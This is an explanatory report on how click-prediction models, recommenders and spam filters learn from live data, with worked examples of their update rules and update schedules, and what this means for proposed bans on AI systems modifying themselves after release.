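# Online learning in advertising, recommendation and spam filtering, and what it implies for bans on AI self-modification

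## How a model learns while it is in use

Online learning means updating a machine-learning model with new data as the data arrive, while people are using the model. Companies have relied on it for about two decades to predict which advertisements people will click, recommend songs and videos, and filter spam. The right answers in these jobs keep changing because advertisers write new ads every day, people's tastes shift, and spammers change their wording once a filter catches them. A model trained on last year's data therefore gets steadily less accurate. Engineers call this loss of accuracy staleness and the change that causes it concept drift.

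### Weights and the gradient step

A model here is a formula with many adjustable values, called weights, which together with the input determine the output. Training is the search for good weights. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes a simple model that Google used to estimate the probability that a searcher would click a given ad. The input is a list of features, such as a word in the query or a phrase in the ad, and each feature has a weight. The model adds up the weights of the features present and converts the sum s into a probability between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^−s).

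Suppose, with invented figures, that an ad for running shoes has three features present, with weights −1.5, 0.3 and −0.8. They sum to −2.0, so the predicted probability of a click is 1/(1 + e^2), or 11.9%. The user then clicks. The size of the model's error on this example is its loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened: −ln 0.119, or 2.13. The gradient is the rate at which the loss would rise if a given weight rose a little. For this model it comes out as (p − y) times the feature's value, where p is the prediction and y is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. All three features have the value 1, so all three gradients are 0.119 − 1 = −0.881. The update rule is:

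new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets how much one example can change the model's weights. At a rate of 0.1, each weight rises by 0.088, to −1.412, 0.388 and −0.712. If the same ad appeared again in the same circumstances, the model would predict a 15.0% chance of a click, and its loss on a second click would be 1.90.

If the user had not clicked, each weight would have gone down by 0.012 and the prediction would have fallen to 11.5%. So a click moves the weights about seven times as far as a non-click does. If users really do click 11.9% of the time, non-clicks are about seven times as common as clicks, so the upward and downward changes cancel on average and the weights stay about where they are. If the true rate climbs to 20%, the upward changes outweigh the downward ones until the prediction catches up, without anyone having to notice that the rate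 has changed.

Training on a stored body of data uses the same step. Google's *Linear regression*, part of an introductory course, sets out the loop: compute the loss, find the direction that reduces it, move the weights a small amount that way, and repeat until the loss stops falling, which takes about 1,000 rounds in the course's example. An online learner makes the same small moves but has no point at which it finishes. Google's click model needed each example only once, as it came off a stream of new clicks and non-clicks. The model had billions of weights, but a single example typically had only hundreds of features present, so one click altered a few hundred weights and left the rest alone. (Google used a refinement of the step, FTRL-Proximal, which keeps many weights at exactly zero to save memory.)

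In that system, Google trained one copy of the model and served predictions from replicas in many data centres. Large recommenders mostly still work this way. A trainer takes the gradient steps and periodically sends new weights to the serving machines.

### How often the weights change

A frozen model has weights that do not change while it is in use. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have mostly worked this way. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a linear process in which developers train the model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it. They may later collect feedback and build a successor, but conversations with users do not change the deployed model's weights. Freezing does little harm when the patterns the model learned stay the same, but its predictions can fail abruptly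 when they change. Google's *Production ML systems* gives the example of a model that predicts flower purchases and was trained only on data from July and August. It works for several months, then makes very bad predictions around Valentine's Day.

The usual remedy is batch retraining, in which the operator periodically trains a new version on stored data and replaces the old one. The acceptable interval depends on the product. Zinkevich, in *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to engineering practice at Google, advises teams to find out how much quality they lose with a model that is a day, a week or a quarter old. By his account, search in Google's app store can suffer in under a month without an update, most ad systems must update daily because new ads arrive daily, and any learned spam model needs updating at least daily.

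*TransAct* (Xia, Badani and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of a new ranking model on live visitors to Pinterest, an image-sharing service. One version kept fixed weights and another was retrained regularly. The fixed version began well ahead of the older design, but its advantage shrank over two weeks. Retraining on fresh data kept engagement higher than leaving the weights fixed. Pinterest settled on training the model from scratch twice a week, a compromise between staleness and computing cost.

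Faster schedules usually start from the current weights instead. *Adaptive Dense-to-Sparse Paradigm for Pruning Online Recommendation System with Non-Stationary Data* (2020) defines this incremental training exactly. At the end of each interval of length Δ, the trainer updates the last version of the model by gradient descent on the data that arrived during that interval. The updated model is then served unchanged until the next interval ends. The method assumes that drift is gradual, so that if Δ is short, the next interval will resemble the last one. Training must also finish within Δ, which limits the number of passes over the data.

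ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, shortened the interval to minutes. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a model first trains in a batch stage, with one pass over stored history, and then in an online stage, on user actions as they come in. ByteDance sends the weights for particular users and items to the serving machines every minute or so. The weights of the shared neural network change more slowly, and ByteDance sends those once a day.

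Liu and colleagues also tested how much shorter update intervals help, using seven days of public ad-click data. They trained a model on five days and simulated online learning on the other two. They measured AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Without further updates, the model scored about 79.4%. Sending new weights every five hours raised that to 79.66%, every hour to 79.78%, and every half hour to 79.80%. Hourly updates gave nearly all of the gain on this dataset, though Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible.

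Recommenders described in 2026 include some that update faster than ByteDance's and some that update more slowly. At the Russian streaming service Yandex Music, the serving machines receive new weights every 10 minutes, according to the *Sona Technical Report* (2026). The median delay between a listener's action and the arrival of weights that reflect it is 45 minutes, including a deliberate 15-minute wait while the system groups the listener's actions into a session. The component that gives each track its identifying code stays fixed, and a larger "teacher" model, which supplies training targets, is updated in the trainer once a day. *Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Meta, the stored representation of a video on Instagram Reels reaches the serving machines in about 20 seconds.

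The most extreme form of online learning updates the serving model after every example. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (Yao, Halpern and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by people at Google, calls this "extremely rare" in commercial recommenders because the infrastructure is so hard to build. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) describes a design that comes closer than most. The machines that serve recommendations also do some of the learning, using idle capacity to make small adjustments to their own weights within the hour. Every hour they take a full set of weights from the trainer so that errors do not build up, and full retraining can follow after days or weeks.

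There is no mathematical boundary between batch retraining and online learning. The incremental procedure looks like batch retraining when Δ is a month, and when Δ is ten minutes it is a streaming recommender, whose trainer continuously processes user events and sends out new weights at short intervals. Google's course defines dynamic training as training "continuously or at least frequently", which sets no exact boundary. Retraining from scratch does differ from updating the old weights, because it discards whatever the old version learned from data no longer in the training set. But operators combine the two, as ByteDance does, and data from use determine the new weights either way.

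The interval between versions determines who approves a release. An engineer can review a monthly version and decide whether to release it. Yandex Music's schedule produces 144 versions a day, too many for people to review one by one. Zinkevich advises teams to test each model on held-out data just before it goes live, and to withhold it if the results look wrong. Many teams that deploy continuously run such a check on AUC. People then decide how the test passes or blocks versions, and seldom judge an individual version themselves.

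Seen this way, a frozen model and a streaming recommender are more alike than their names suggest. Each copy of the Yandex model that serves listeners is frozen for ten minutes. According to the Oxford piece, the gap between training and deployment is valuable because it lets evaluators test the exact model that users will get. Ten minutes is long enough for an automatic test but not for review by a panel of experts. Some language models fall in between. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) reports that Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, updates its Tab model several times a day.

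### Changing the weights and changing the input

A recommender can also adapt to a person without changing its weights, because its output depends on its input too, and the input can include what the user did a minute ago. Pinterest's model takes in each user's last 100 actions, so someone who saves three pictures of bicycles may find more bicycles on the next page, though the weights have not changed. When Xia and colleagues removed these recent actions from the input in offline tests, the model ranked pictures that users went on to save among its top three 8.6% less often. In the live experiment, adding them raised the number of saves by 11%. It also reduced the range of topics each user saw by 2% to 3%, which Xia and colleagues attributed to the model's new emphasis on short-term interests. They countered this by hiding a random stretch of recent actions during training. The model's weights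 change only twice a week, so the narrowing that people complain about in systems that learn from their users can also arise through the input.

Yao and colleagues hold every weight constant while a simulated user picks one item after another. The recommendations still change after each choice because the model recomputes its representation of the user from a history that now includes that choice.

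Some designs blur the line between changing a model's weights and changing its inputs. In matrix factorisation, an older method of recommendation, every user and every item has its own short list of learned numbers, or weights, and multiplying the two lists together gives a predicted rating. *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (2021) points out that a system can respond to a user's new action by immediately retraining that user's list, or it can compute the list from past behaviour, for instance by averaging the lists of the items in the user's history. The second design has no user weights to retrain. The two designs may recommend much the same things, but a rule about changing weights would cover only the first.

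Instagram's system poses the opposite problem, because it uses a gradient step to copy values instead of learning them. It keeps a table with an entry for each video. To update an entry, the trainer sets the gradient to the old value minus the desired value and the learning rate to 1, so the new value is exactly the desired one. The table is part of the model and its entries change within seconds, but another part of the model computes each entry from the video's features.

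The distinction matters most when something goes wrong. The Oxford piece compares a harmful document that a chatbot retrieves, which someone can delete, with a harmful pattern in the weights, which no one knows how to remove reliably. A user's recent history is like the document, because it affects only that user's recommendations and erasing it ends the effect. A change in the shared weights affects every user and lasts until later training reverses it or the operator restores an earlier version.

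### From spam filters to streaming recommenders

The descriptions below of click-prediction systems from 2008, 2010 and 2017 come from the survey of earlier work in *A Unified Batch Online Learning Framework for Click Prediction* (2018).

- 2002: The programmer Paul Graham publishes *A Plan for Spam*, an essay that popularises filters which learn word probabilities from a user's own mail.
- 2008: Ciaramita, Murdock and Plachouras propose online click prediction with a multi-layer neural network.
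- 2010: Graepel and colleagues at Microsoft describe a large online click predictor and the practicalities of deploying it.
- 2013: Google's engineers publish their account of the click model described above.
- 2014: Facebook, with over 750 million daily users, publishes *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), on a click model that combines decision trees with a weighted sum like Google's.
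- 2017: Tencent, the Chinese internet company, reports a click predictor similar to Microsoft's.
- 2022: ByteDance describes minute-by-minute updates to models several terabytes in size.
- 2025: Late in the year Meta puts its seconds-fresh video table into production on Instagram Reels.
- 2026: In May, *Rec-Distill* (2026) describes batch training followed by streaming training as the general pattern in industrial recommendation and advertising. In August, Yandex Music reports its ten-minute cycle, and *TAGR* (2026) describes continual training for live-stream advertising at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users.

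Some proposals to restrict AI would forbid systems from modifying themselves after release, though their wording varies a good deal. Read literally, they appear to cover the systems in this list, whose weights change in response to data from their use, often many times a day and without a person approving each change. Either such a ban would cover a large part of the ordinary internet, or it is meant to be narrower and needs wording that says so. Which of these is right depends partly on whether, over the past two decades, learning from live data has caused harms that a frozen model would have avoided.

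## Click-prediction models in advertising

Search engines auction the ad space around their results, holding a new auction for almost every query. To run each one, the search engine needs to estimate how likely the user is to click each ad. Google and Microsoft have both published how their click models learn, so anyone can calculate by hand how a single click changes a single weight.

### Why an auction needs a click probability

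Advertisers bid an amount per click on keywords that suit their product, and they pay only if a user clicks. A search engine that ranked ads by bid alone might give its best position to an expensive ad that nobody wants, and earn nothing from it. It therefore ranks them by expected revenue, which is the bid multiplied by the probability of a click. Quiñonero Candela, Graepel and colleagues (2010), in *Click Prediction with adPredictor at Microsoft Advertising*, give a simplified example in which three ads compete for the query "flowers":

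| Ad | Bid per click | Click probability | Score | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.00 | 10% | $0.10 | $0.80 |
| B | $2.00 | 4% | $0.08 | $1.25 |
| C | $0.10 | 50% | $0.05 | $0.05 |

Ad B has the highest bid but comes second, because few people are likely to click it. Each ad's price is the score of the ad below it divided by its own click probability, which is just enough to keep its place. For ad A, that is $0.08 / 10% = $0.80. Ad C has no ad below it, so it pays a minimum price. Graepel, Quiñonero Candela and colleagues (2010), in *Web-Scale Bayesian Click-Through Rate Prediction for Sponsored Search Advertising*, explain that tying the price to the next ad's score is meant to stop advertisers from constantly adjusting their bids.

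An error in the click probability affects both the ranking and the price. Suppose the model gives ad B a probability of 6% when the true figure is 4%. B's score rises to $0.12 and it takes the top position. Its advertiser now pays $0.10 / 6%, or $1.67 per click, up from $1.25. The search engine also loses money, because it earns 4% of $1.67, or 6.7 cents, each time it shows B at the top, while A would have brought in 8 cents. *Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions* (2024) measures the same kind of loss as regret, which is the revenue an auctioneer would have earned with the true click rates minus the revenue it did earn.

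If the model overestimated the click rates of all three ads by half, the ranking and A's and B's prices would stay the same, because the error would cancel. But search engines often choose to show no ads at all, and that decision depends on the absolute level of the predictions. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022), an account of Google's search-ad model, gives both reasons for wanting accurate predictions as well as the right order. For the query "yarn for sale", the model might predict a click rate of 15.3% for one shop's ad and 10.4% for another's. Getting those figures right takes more than knowing which shop is more relevant, and the right figures change over time.

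A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often clicks occur, so that when it predicts 2%, about 2% of cases end in a click. Ordinary training brings predictions and clicks into line on average, but individual predictions can still be wrong in ways that offset each other. McMahan and colleagues therefore added a correction after the model. The simplest version replaces a prediction p with γp^κ and fits the constants γ and κ to observed clicks. A more flexible version, a rising curve made of straight pieces, greatly reduced the remaining bias for very low and very high predictions. The researchers also warned that no one can guarantee the effect of such a correction in theory, because the corrected predictions influence which ads run and therefore which clicks the system observes next.

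A calibrated model can still rank ads badly. A model that predicted the average click rate for every ad would be calibrated overall but useless for choosing between them. Microsoft's team tried to calibrate naive Bayes, an older method that learns the effect of each feature separately, by adjusting its predictions with a rising curve. This correction cannot make the model better at telling clicked ads from unclicked ones, because it leaves the order of the predictions unchanged.

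### How Google updates a weight

Google's 2013 model, which the previous section worked through, is a logistic regression. Its data is sparse, meaning that each example has only a small fraction of the possible features. Google changed the learning rate of the plain gradient step and the way the model's weights are stored.

The standard method uses one learning rate for the whole model and lowers it as examples accumulate. McMahan and colleagues explain the trouble with a thought experiment about ten coins. A single model estimates each coin's chance of landing heads, and sees one flip of one coin per round. If most of the flips are of the first coin, the shared rate keeps falling anyway, and by the time another coin gets its first few flips the model hardly responds to them. Google's model gives each weight its own rate:

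rate = α / (β + √n)

Here n is the sum of the squares of that weight's past gradients, and engineers choose the constants α and β. If α is 0.1 and β is 1, a weight for a common word might have an n of 10,000 and a rate of 0.001, while the weight for a new ad might have an n of 0.25 and a rate of 0.067. The model therefore adjusts the ad's weight faster than the word's. In Google's test, giving each weight its own rate cut AUC loss (one minus AUC) by 11.2%, and the engineers considered even a 1% cut large.

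FTRL-Proximal, short for "follow the proximally regularised leader", is the rule that turns past gradients into weights. Ordinary gradient descent stores each weight and adjusts it. FTRL-Proximal works out each weight afresh, as the value of w that makes this sum smallest:

(sum of past gradients) × w + ½ Σ sₖ(w − wₖ)² + λ₁|w|

The first term favours a weight that would have reduced the loss on past examples. The second keeps w close to its earlier values wₖ, and the third, called L1 regularisation, adds a cost for any weight other than zero. The minimum has an exact formula. To use it, the system needs only two stored numbers for each weight, the n above and a running total z, both of which start at zero. For every feature present in an example, it does the following:

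1. Compute the weight. If |z| is no greater than λ₁, then w = 0. Otherwise w = −(z − sign(z) × λ₁) / ((β + √n)/α + λ₂), where λ₂ is an optional constant that shrinks large weights.
2. Add up the weights of the features present and convert the sum into a prediction p.
3. When the outcome y arrives, compute the gradient g = (p − y) × the feature's value.
4. Compute s = (√(n + g²) − √n)/α. Then add g − s × w to z, and add g² to n.

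A model with a single feature of value 1, α = 0.1, β = 1 and no regularisation starts with a weight of zero, so it predicts a click probability of 0.5. If the user clicks, the gradient is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so n becomes 0.25 and z becomes −0.5. The new weight is 0.5 / ((1 + 0.5)/0.1), or about 0.033.

The same ad appears again. The predicted click probability is 0.508, and this time the user does not click. The gradient is 0.508, n rises to 0.508 and the weight falls to 0.0037. Plain gradient descent gives the same weight, since at a learning rate of 0.0584 a gradient of 0.508 lowers it by 0.0297. The two methods always agree when both regularisation constants are zero. The weight stays above zero partly because the learning rate fell from 0.067 for the click to 0.0584 for the non-click.

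With λ₁ set to 1 instead, the weight stays at zero after the first click, when z is −0.5, and after the second, when z is −1.0. A third click takes z to −1.5, and the weight becomes 0.027. Evidence accumulates in z from the first click, but the feature has no effect on predictions until the magnitude of z exceeds λ₁.

FTRL-Proximal sets many weights to exactly zero, which saves memory because the copies of the model that serve predictions can leave those weights out. In some of Google's models, half of the features occurred only once in billions of training examples. McMahan and colleagues compared FTRL-Proximal with a simpler rule that held each weight at zero until its feature had appeared a set number of times and then used gradient descent. The simpler rule needed more than three times as many non-zero weights to match FTRL-Proximal's accuracy. Regularised dual averaging needed only 3%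 more non-zero weights than FTRL-Proximal, but its AUC loss was 0.6% worse, which Google considered significant.

Google also saved memory during training by leaving the rarest features out of the model. A filter counts how often each feature appears, and the model creates an entry for it only after the count passes a threshold. A threshold of two saved 66% of the memory and raised AUC loss by only 0.008%. Training therefore adds new weights to the click model as well as changing existing ones, without needing an engineer to approve each addition.

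Because clicks are rare, Google also reduces its training data by using every query that led to a click but only a fraction of the rest. This alone would make the model overestimate the probability of a click. So if the system keeps one in ten of the queries without clicks, it multiplies the loss on each of them by ten, which makes the gradients the same on average as they would be with the full data.

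### Predicting each example before learning from it

Google tests its model with progressive validation, because the usual held-back test data is soon out of date for a model that changes all day. Computing the gradient for each example already requires a prediction, so the system records that prediction and compares it with the outcome before updating the weights. In the worked example above, the two recorded predictions are 0.5, followed by a click, and 0.508, followed by no click, with losses of 0.693 and 0.710. Both are fair tests because the model had not yet learned from the outcome it was predicting.

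McMahan and colleagues list several advantages of using every example for both testing and training. The test sets are huge, so small improvements are detectable. The results also closely resemble live performance, because they measure the current weights on the newest data. The engineers total the results hourly and break them down by country, topic and page layout, since a small average gain can hide a loss in one country.

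The average log loss of a click-prediction model depends on how predictable the clicks are as well as on the quality of the model. Even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.693 if the true click rate is 50%, and 0.098 if it is 2%. Click rates differ between countries and queries, so the average loss can change over the course of a day even when the quality of the model does not. Google therefore does not read much into the loss itself and compares each model with a baseline on the same examples.

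Progressive validation covers only ads that the system chose to show, partly based on the model's own predictions. If the model wrongly gives an ad a very low probability, the ad rarely runs, so the mistake hardly appears in the results.

Google kept this way of training when it replaced the 2013 design with a neural network. Anil and colleagues describe a model with billions of weights that has trained on more than a hundred billion examples, in one chronological pass through the logs, and continues to train on new examples as they arrive. They found online learning best in practice because click data changes so much. The model uses AdaGrad, which also gives each weight its own learning rate based on its past gradients. One drawback of the network is that training it twice on the same data with the same settings can produce noticeably different models.

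### Microsoft's and Facebook's designs

Microsoft's adPredictor also keeps two numbers per weight, a mean that gives the best estimate of the weight and a variance that represents how uncertain the estimate is. Microsoft chose it through a company-wide competition for the most accurate and scalable click predictor. According to Graepel and colleagues, it replaced Bing's earlier model in the summer of 2009 and later handled all of the search engine's sponsored-search traffic.

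adPredictor predicts the probability of a click by adding up the means of the active weights, dividing by √(β² + the sum of their variances), and looking up the result on the cumulative normal curve. (This β, a different constant from Google's, represents random noise in users' behaviour.) When the outcome arrives, adPredictor updates the weights by Bayes' rule, with an approximation that keeps the arithmetic simple. Each mean moves in proportion to its variance, so the most uncertain weights change the most.

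Suppose, with invented figures, that an ad impression has two active weights, both with a mean of zero. The weight for a new ad has a variance of 1, and the weight for a common word has a variance of 0.01. With β at 1, the model predicts a 50% chance of a click. After a click, the new ad's mean rises to 0.56 and its variance falls to 0.68, while the word's mean rises to only 0.006. The model then predicts a 67% chance of a click for the same pair.

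Google's per-weight learning rates have much the same effect, and McMahan and colleagues derive a rough uncertainty score from them. The Bayesian version makes the uncertainty explicit. Quiñonero Candela and colleagues compare 3 clicks out of 12 showings with 30 out of 100. The click rates are 25% and 30%, but the true rate is far less certain after only 12 showings. A search engine can use that information to try out uncertain ads, for instance by Thompson sampling, which ranks ads using weights drawn at random from their distributions.

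As data accumulates, the model becomes more certain of its weights and their variances shrink. A weight that has been updated on millions of examples then barely moves, even when users' behaviour has changed. Microsoft's team lists "forgetting with time" among the problems to deal with.

Facebook's 2014 system combined decision trees with logistic regression. The trees sorted each example into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions about the user and the ad, and these groups became the features of the logistic regression. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* reports that the combination beat either method alone by more than 3%.

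The trees and the logistic regression can also learn at different speeds. Building hundreds of trees from hundreds of millions of examples could take over 24 hours on a single processor core, so Facebook's engineers proposed rebuilding the trees every day or every few days. The logistic regression on top could learn from clicks almost as they happened.

### What an out-of-date model costs

Facebook's engineers measured how a model's age affects its accuracy. They trained two models, the trees alone and the combined system, on one day of data, then tested them with fixed weights on each of the next six days. They scored each model by normalised entropy, which is its average loss divided by the loss of a model that always predicts the overall click rate, so lower is better. Both models became less accurate as the gap between training and testing grew, and the engineers estimated that retraining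 daily instead of weekly would reduce normalised entropy by about 1%.

That is roughly a third of Facebook's gain from combining the two kinds of model, which is a lot for a change of schedule. But a week-old model is still usable. The test also ran on logged data, so it could not show how a stale model would have changed the choice of ads.

*X-split Argus* (Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes Yandex engineers, reports a similar test on a system that bids for ad space on about a hundred thousand page views a second. The team froze the model's weights and measured its advantage over the production system after gaps of zero to four days between training and testing. The advantage shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. With a one-day gap, the new model's advantage over the older design was 0.81%, so at that pace it would disappear in a little over two weeks,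 though a four-day test cannot show whether the decline would stay so steady.

In this test the model received up-to-date user histories throughout, so fresh inputs did not make up for old weights. Other results suggest that a system can tolerate some delay in its inputs. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) describes an ad system at Yandex in which a large model summarises each user's history in advance. The system refreshes the summary when the user clicks an ad, and otherwise once a week. The researchers found that out-of-date summaries were still useful enough for this low-compute schedule to work.

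### How often ad models update now

Ploshkin and colleagues responded to their result by updating the model every day on the latest three days of data. The model is one to two days behind by the time it is in use. They found a larger advantage with no delay, and expect more frequent updates to bring further gains.

Google updates its ad models faster. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation* (Kurian, Sardashti and colleagues, 2025) describes how a new model first trains on many months of past data in a couple of days, usually on 64 to 256 of Google's own chips. Once it has caught up, it trains only on new data as it comes in, normally on one to four chips. Training runs in cycles of, for example, an hour, and the system saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at the end of each cycle. If a cycle fails, the system goes back to the last checkpoint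 and trains on the same data again. Some errors, such as a number growing too large for the computer to represent, stop training until a person steps in.

At the Chinese search company Baidu, new versions of the click model go live every hour, according to *GRAB* (2026). Tencent updates its model more often. *LFM4Ads* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-terabyte model that learns from tens of billions of examples a day, most of them from ordinary content rather than ads. Tencent updates the weights of this model, and of the smaller models that depend on it, whenever a user's reaction to an ad arrives. Each reaction triggers training, but the machines choosing ads may not receive new weights after every click.

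Advertisers also want to predict purchases, which is harder to learn online because a purchase can come days after a click. Until then, the system cannot tell a slow buyer from someone who will never buy. *TWICE* (2026) proposes turning outcomes into training records as they mature. Each run loads the previous checkpoint, learns only from the records released since, and saves a new checkpoint.

These schedules range from daily updates to an update after each user reaction. The companies adopted them for commercial reasons, because a gain of a fraction of a percent in accuracy is worth a great deal when the model prices billions of auctions. The evidence from Facebook and from Ploshkin and colleagues suggests that if a rule froze the weights, an ad system would keep working but get steadily worse until its operators replaced the model.

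### What a click model can and cannot do

A click model receives a description of a query, a user and an ad, and returns one number. The auction, not the model, chooses the ad and sets the price, using rules that people wrote and bids that advertisers made. The model responds to a click only by making the small changes to its stored numbers described above.

Online learning also does not change the model's objective, which is to reduce one fixed loss. The update rule uses the example, the stored numbers and a few constants set by engineers. The model cannot raise its own learning rate, pick its training examples or refuse an update.

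Graepel and colleagues point out that the model's predictions effectively determine which ads appear in its next training sample. *Exploration in Online Advertising Systems with Deep Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2020) reports that ads with high predicted revenue get shown and produce more data, while predictions for the rest are likely to stay inaccurate. This can entrench a mistake, but it happens because of how the system is connected, and the model has no aim of its own.

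The larger changes come from people and, increasingly, from other software. Anil and colleagues say that dozens of engineers may be working on a single important ad model at Google. They also describe a program that searches for better network designs by trying many combinations of layer sizes and learning to favour those that are accurate and stay within a limit on computation set by the engineers. One search found a design that cut the time for each training step by 16% with no loss of accuracy. Gao, Sunkara and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking*, extend this idea at Meta, using AI agents to explore changes to the company's ad-ranking models.

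A ban on updating weights from live data would apply to a click model that adjusts a weight from zero to 0.033. It would not by itself stop an agent from proposing a new model design, although most people would consider that closer to AI improving AI.

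## Spam filters that learn from mail, and attacks on their learning

The data behind a click model changes because people and products change, but a spam filter's data also changes because spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filter. Since the filter learns partly from their mail, spammers can also send messages designed to corrupt what it learns.

### Counting words

Paul Graham first tried to catch spam with hand-written rules. Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his wanted mail. The last few percent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules flagged more wanted mail. Graham, in *A Plan for Spam* (2002), described a method that replaced the rules with word counts:

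1. Keep one collection of spam and one of wanted mail, and count how often each word occurs in each.
2. For each word, divide its spam count by the number of spam messages to get b. Divide twice its wanted count by the number of wanted messages to get g. The word's spam probability is b / (b + g), kept between 0.01 and 0.99. The doubling makes the filter more lenient, because losing a wanted message is worse than seeing some spam.
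3. When a message arrives, take the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5. Multiply the probabilities together to get P, and multiply their complements (one minus each probability) together to get Q. The chance that the message is spam is P / (P + Q), and the filter blocks the message if this exceeds 0.9.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user has 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and a new message arrives with only three words for which the filter has counts.

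| Word | Count in spam | Count in wanted mail | Spam probability | After the user's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refinance | 38 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.951 |
| guarantee | 16 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.809 |
| tonight | 2 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.143 |

P is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.076, and Q is 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.009. The result is 0.076 / 0.085, or 89.4%, so the message just gets through. The user deletes it as spam. Each word's spam count rises by one, the spam collection grows to 1,001 messages, and an identical message would now score 93.2% and go to the spam folder. Most of the change comes from "tonight", which had appeared in spam only twice before, so one more example affects it the most.

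Graham wanted mail programs to have two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam. Any message that the user did not delete with the spam button would count as wanted, so a careless user would mistrain the filter. If the user in the example had pressed the ordinary button, the same message would have scored 71.8% the next time.

Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no wanted mail, though he had trained and tested it on his own mail. He thought each user should have separate word counts. Graham received a lot of mail containing "Lisp", the name of a programming language, and no spam containing it, so the word worked as a kind of password that a spammer who did not know him could not guess.

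SpamBayes, a free filter that people downloaded more than 700,000 times, refined the method. It corrects for words it has seldom seen by mixing each word's observed score p with a prior guess x:

adjusted score = (s × x + N × p) / (s + N)

Here N is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s sets how much weight the guess gets. SpamBayes combines up to 150 words into a score between 0 and 1. By default, it treats messages scoring up to 0.15 as wanted, those above 0.9 as spam, and those in between as "unsure". SpamAssassin, another free filter, combines a similar word-counting component with hand-written rules. It can also train that component automatically on messages that the rules score as clearly spam or clearly wanted, so mistakes in the rules can carry over into the counts without any user involvement.

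The stored counts play the same part as the weights of a click model, and they change whenever the user corrects the filter.

### Online linear filters

Word-counting filters score each word separately, so if "wire" and "transfer" nearly always appear together, they count as two pieces of evidence although they amount to little more than one. Fitting all the weights together reduces this double counting. Goodman and Yih did this in *Online Discriminative Spam Filter Training* (2006), using logistic regression with one weight for each word. Google later used the same method for its click model.

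All the weights start at zero, so the filter gives the first message a 50% chance of being spam. If it is spam, the weight of every word in it rises by 0.01, which is the learning rate of 0.02 times the error of 0.5. If the message has 200 different words and arrives again, its weights sum to 2.0 and the predicted chance of spam is 88%. The error is now 0.12, so the next correction raises each weight by about 0.0024. The filter can thus learn a repeated message quickly, and each further copy changes it less.

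*University of Waterloo Participation in the TREC 2007 Spam Track* (Cormack, 2007) describes a version of the whole program in about 100 lines of code.

### The TREC tests

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested spam filters from 2005 to 2007. The test program gave each filter one message at a time, in date order. The filter classified the message and gave it a score, and the program then supplied the correct classification, as an ideal user would, before presenting the next message. Google's progressive validation also has a model predict first and learn afterwards.

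Cormack (2006), in *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, reports on 53 filters from 17 organisations and 318,482 messages. The public collection combined emails from the energy company Enron, released during a federal investigation, with recent spam that the organisers had altered to look as if it had gone to the same people. These are the results for some of the filters on that collection:

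| Filter | Wanted mail marked as spam | Spam let through | Spam let through if 0.1% of wanted mail is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogofilter (word counts) | 0.01% | 10.47% | 3.4% |
| Compression model, Jozef Stefan Institute | 0.23% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| SpamAssassin, word counts only | 0.25% | 1.29% | 2.6% |
| SpamBayes (word counts) | 0.26% | 4.10% | 6.9% |
| CRM114 | 2.56% | 0.15% | 2.6% |

The first two columns depend heavily on where each filter sets its threshold. Bogofilter rarely blocked wanted mail but let through a tenth of the spam, while CRM114 let through less spam but blocked more wanted mail. The last column gives a fairer comparison, with thresholds adjusted so that every filter blocks the same share of wanted mail.

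After the competition, Goodman and Yih ran their filter on the same collection, and it let through 1.72% of spam at that setting, slightly less than the winner did. But they had tuned the learning rate on this mail. Cormack then ran the filter for them on one person's private mail, which they had never seen, and it let through 6.6% of the spam, compared with 3.9% for Bogofilter.

Real users do not correct a filter the moment a message arrives, so the 2006 tests included a version in which the right answers came after an average delay of 500 to 1,000 messages, or several days of mail (Cormack, 2006, *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview*). The main measure was the ranking error (one minus AUC), the chance that a random spam message gets a lower spam score than a random wanted one. The ranking error of a leading filter, OSBF-Lua, stayed small, but the delay roughly tripled it on the English public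 collection, from 0.054% to 0.167%, and nearly doubled it on one person's private mail, from 0.036% to 0.065%.

### Why a frozen spam filter gets worse

Graham expected word counts to keep up with spammers who disguised their words. If spammers write "m0rtgage" to get past a rule against "mortgage", users will delete some of those messages as spam. The misspelling hardly ever appears in wanted mail, so it soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling. This works only if the counts keep changing, because a frozen filter would treat "m0rtgage" as an unknown word, and Graham gave unknown words a spam probability of 0.4, which is mildly innocent.

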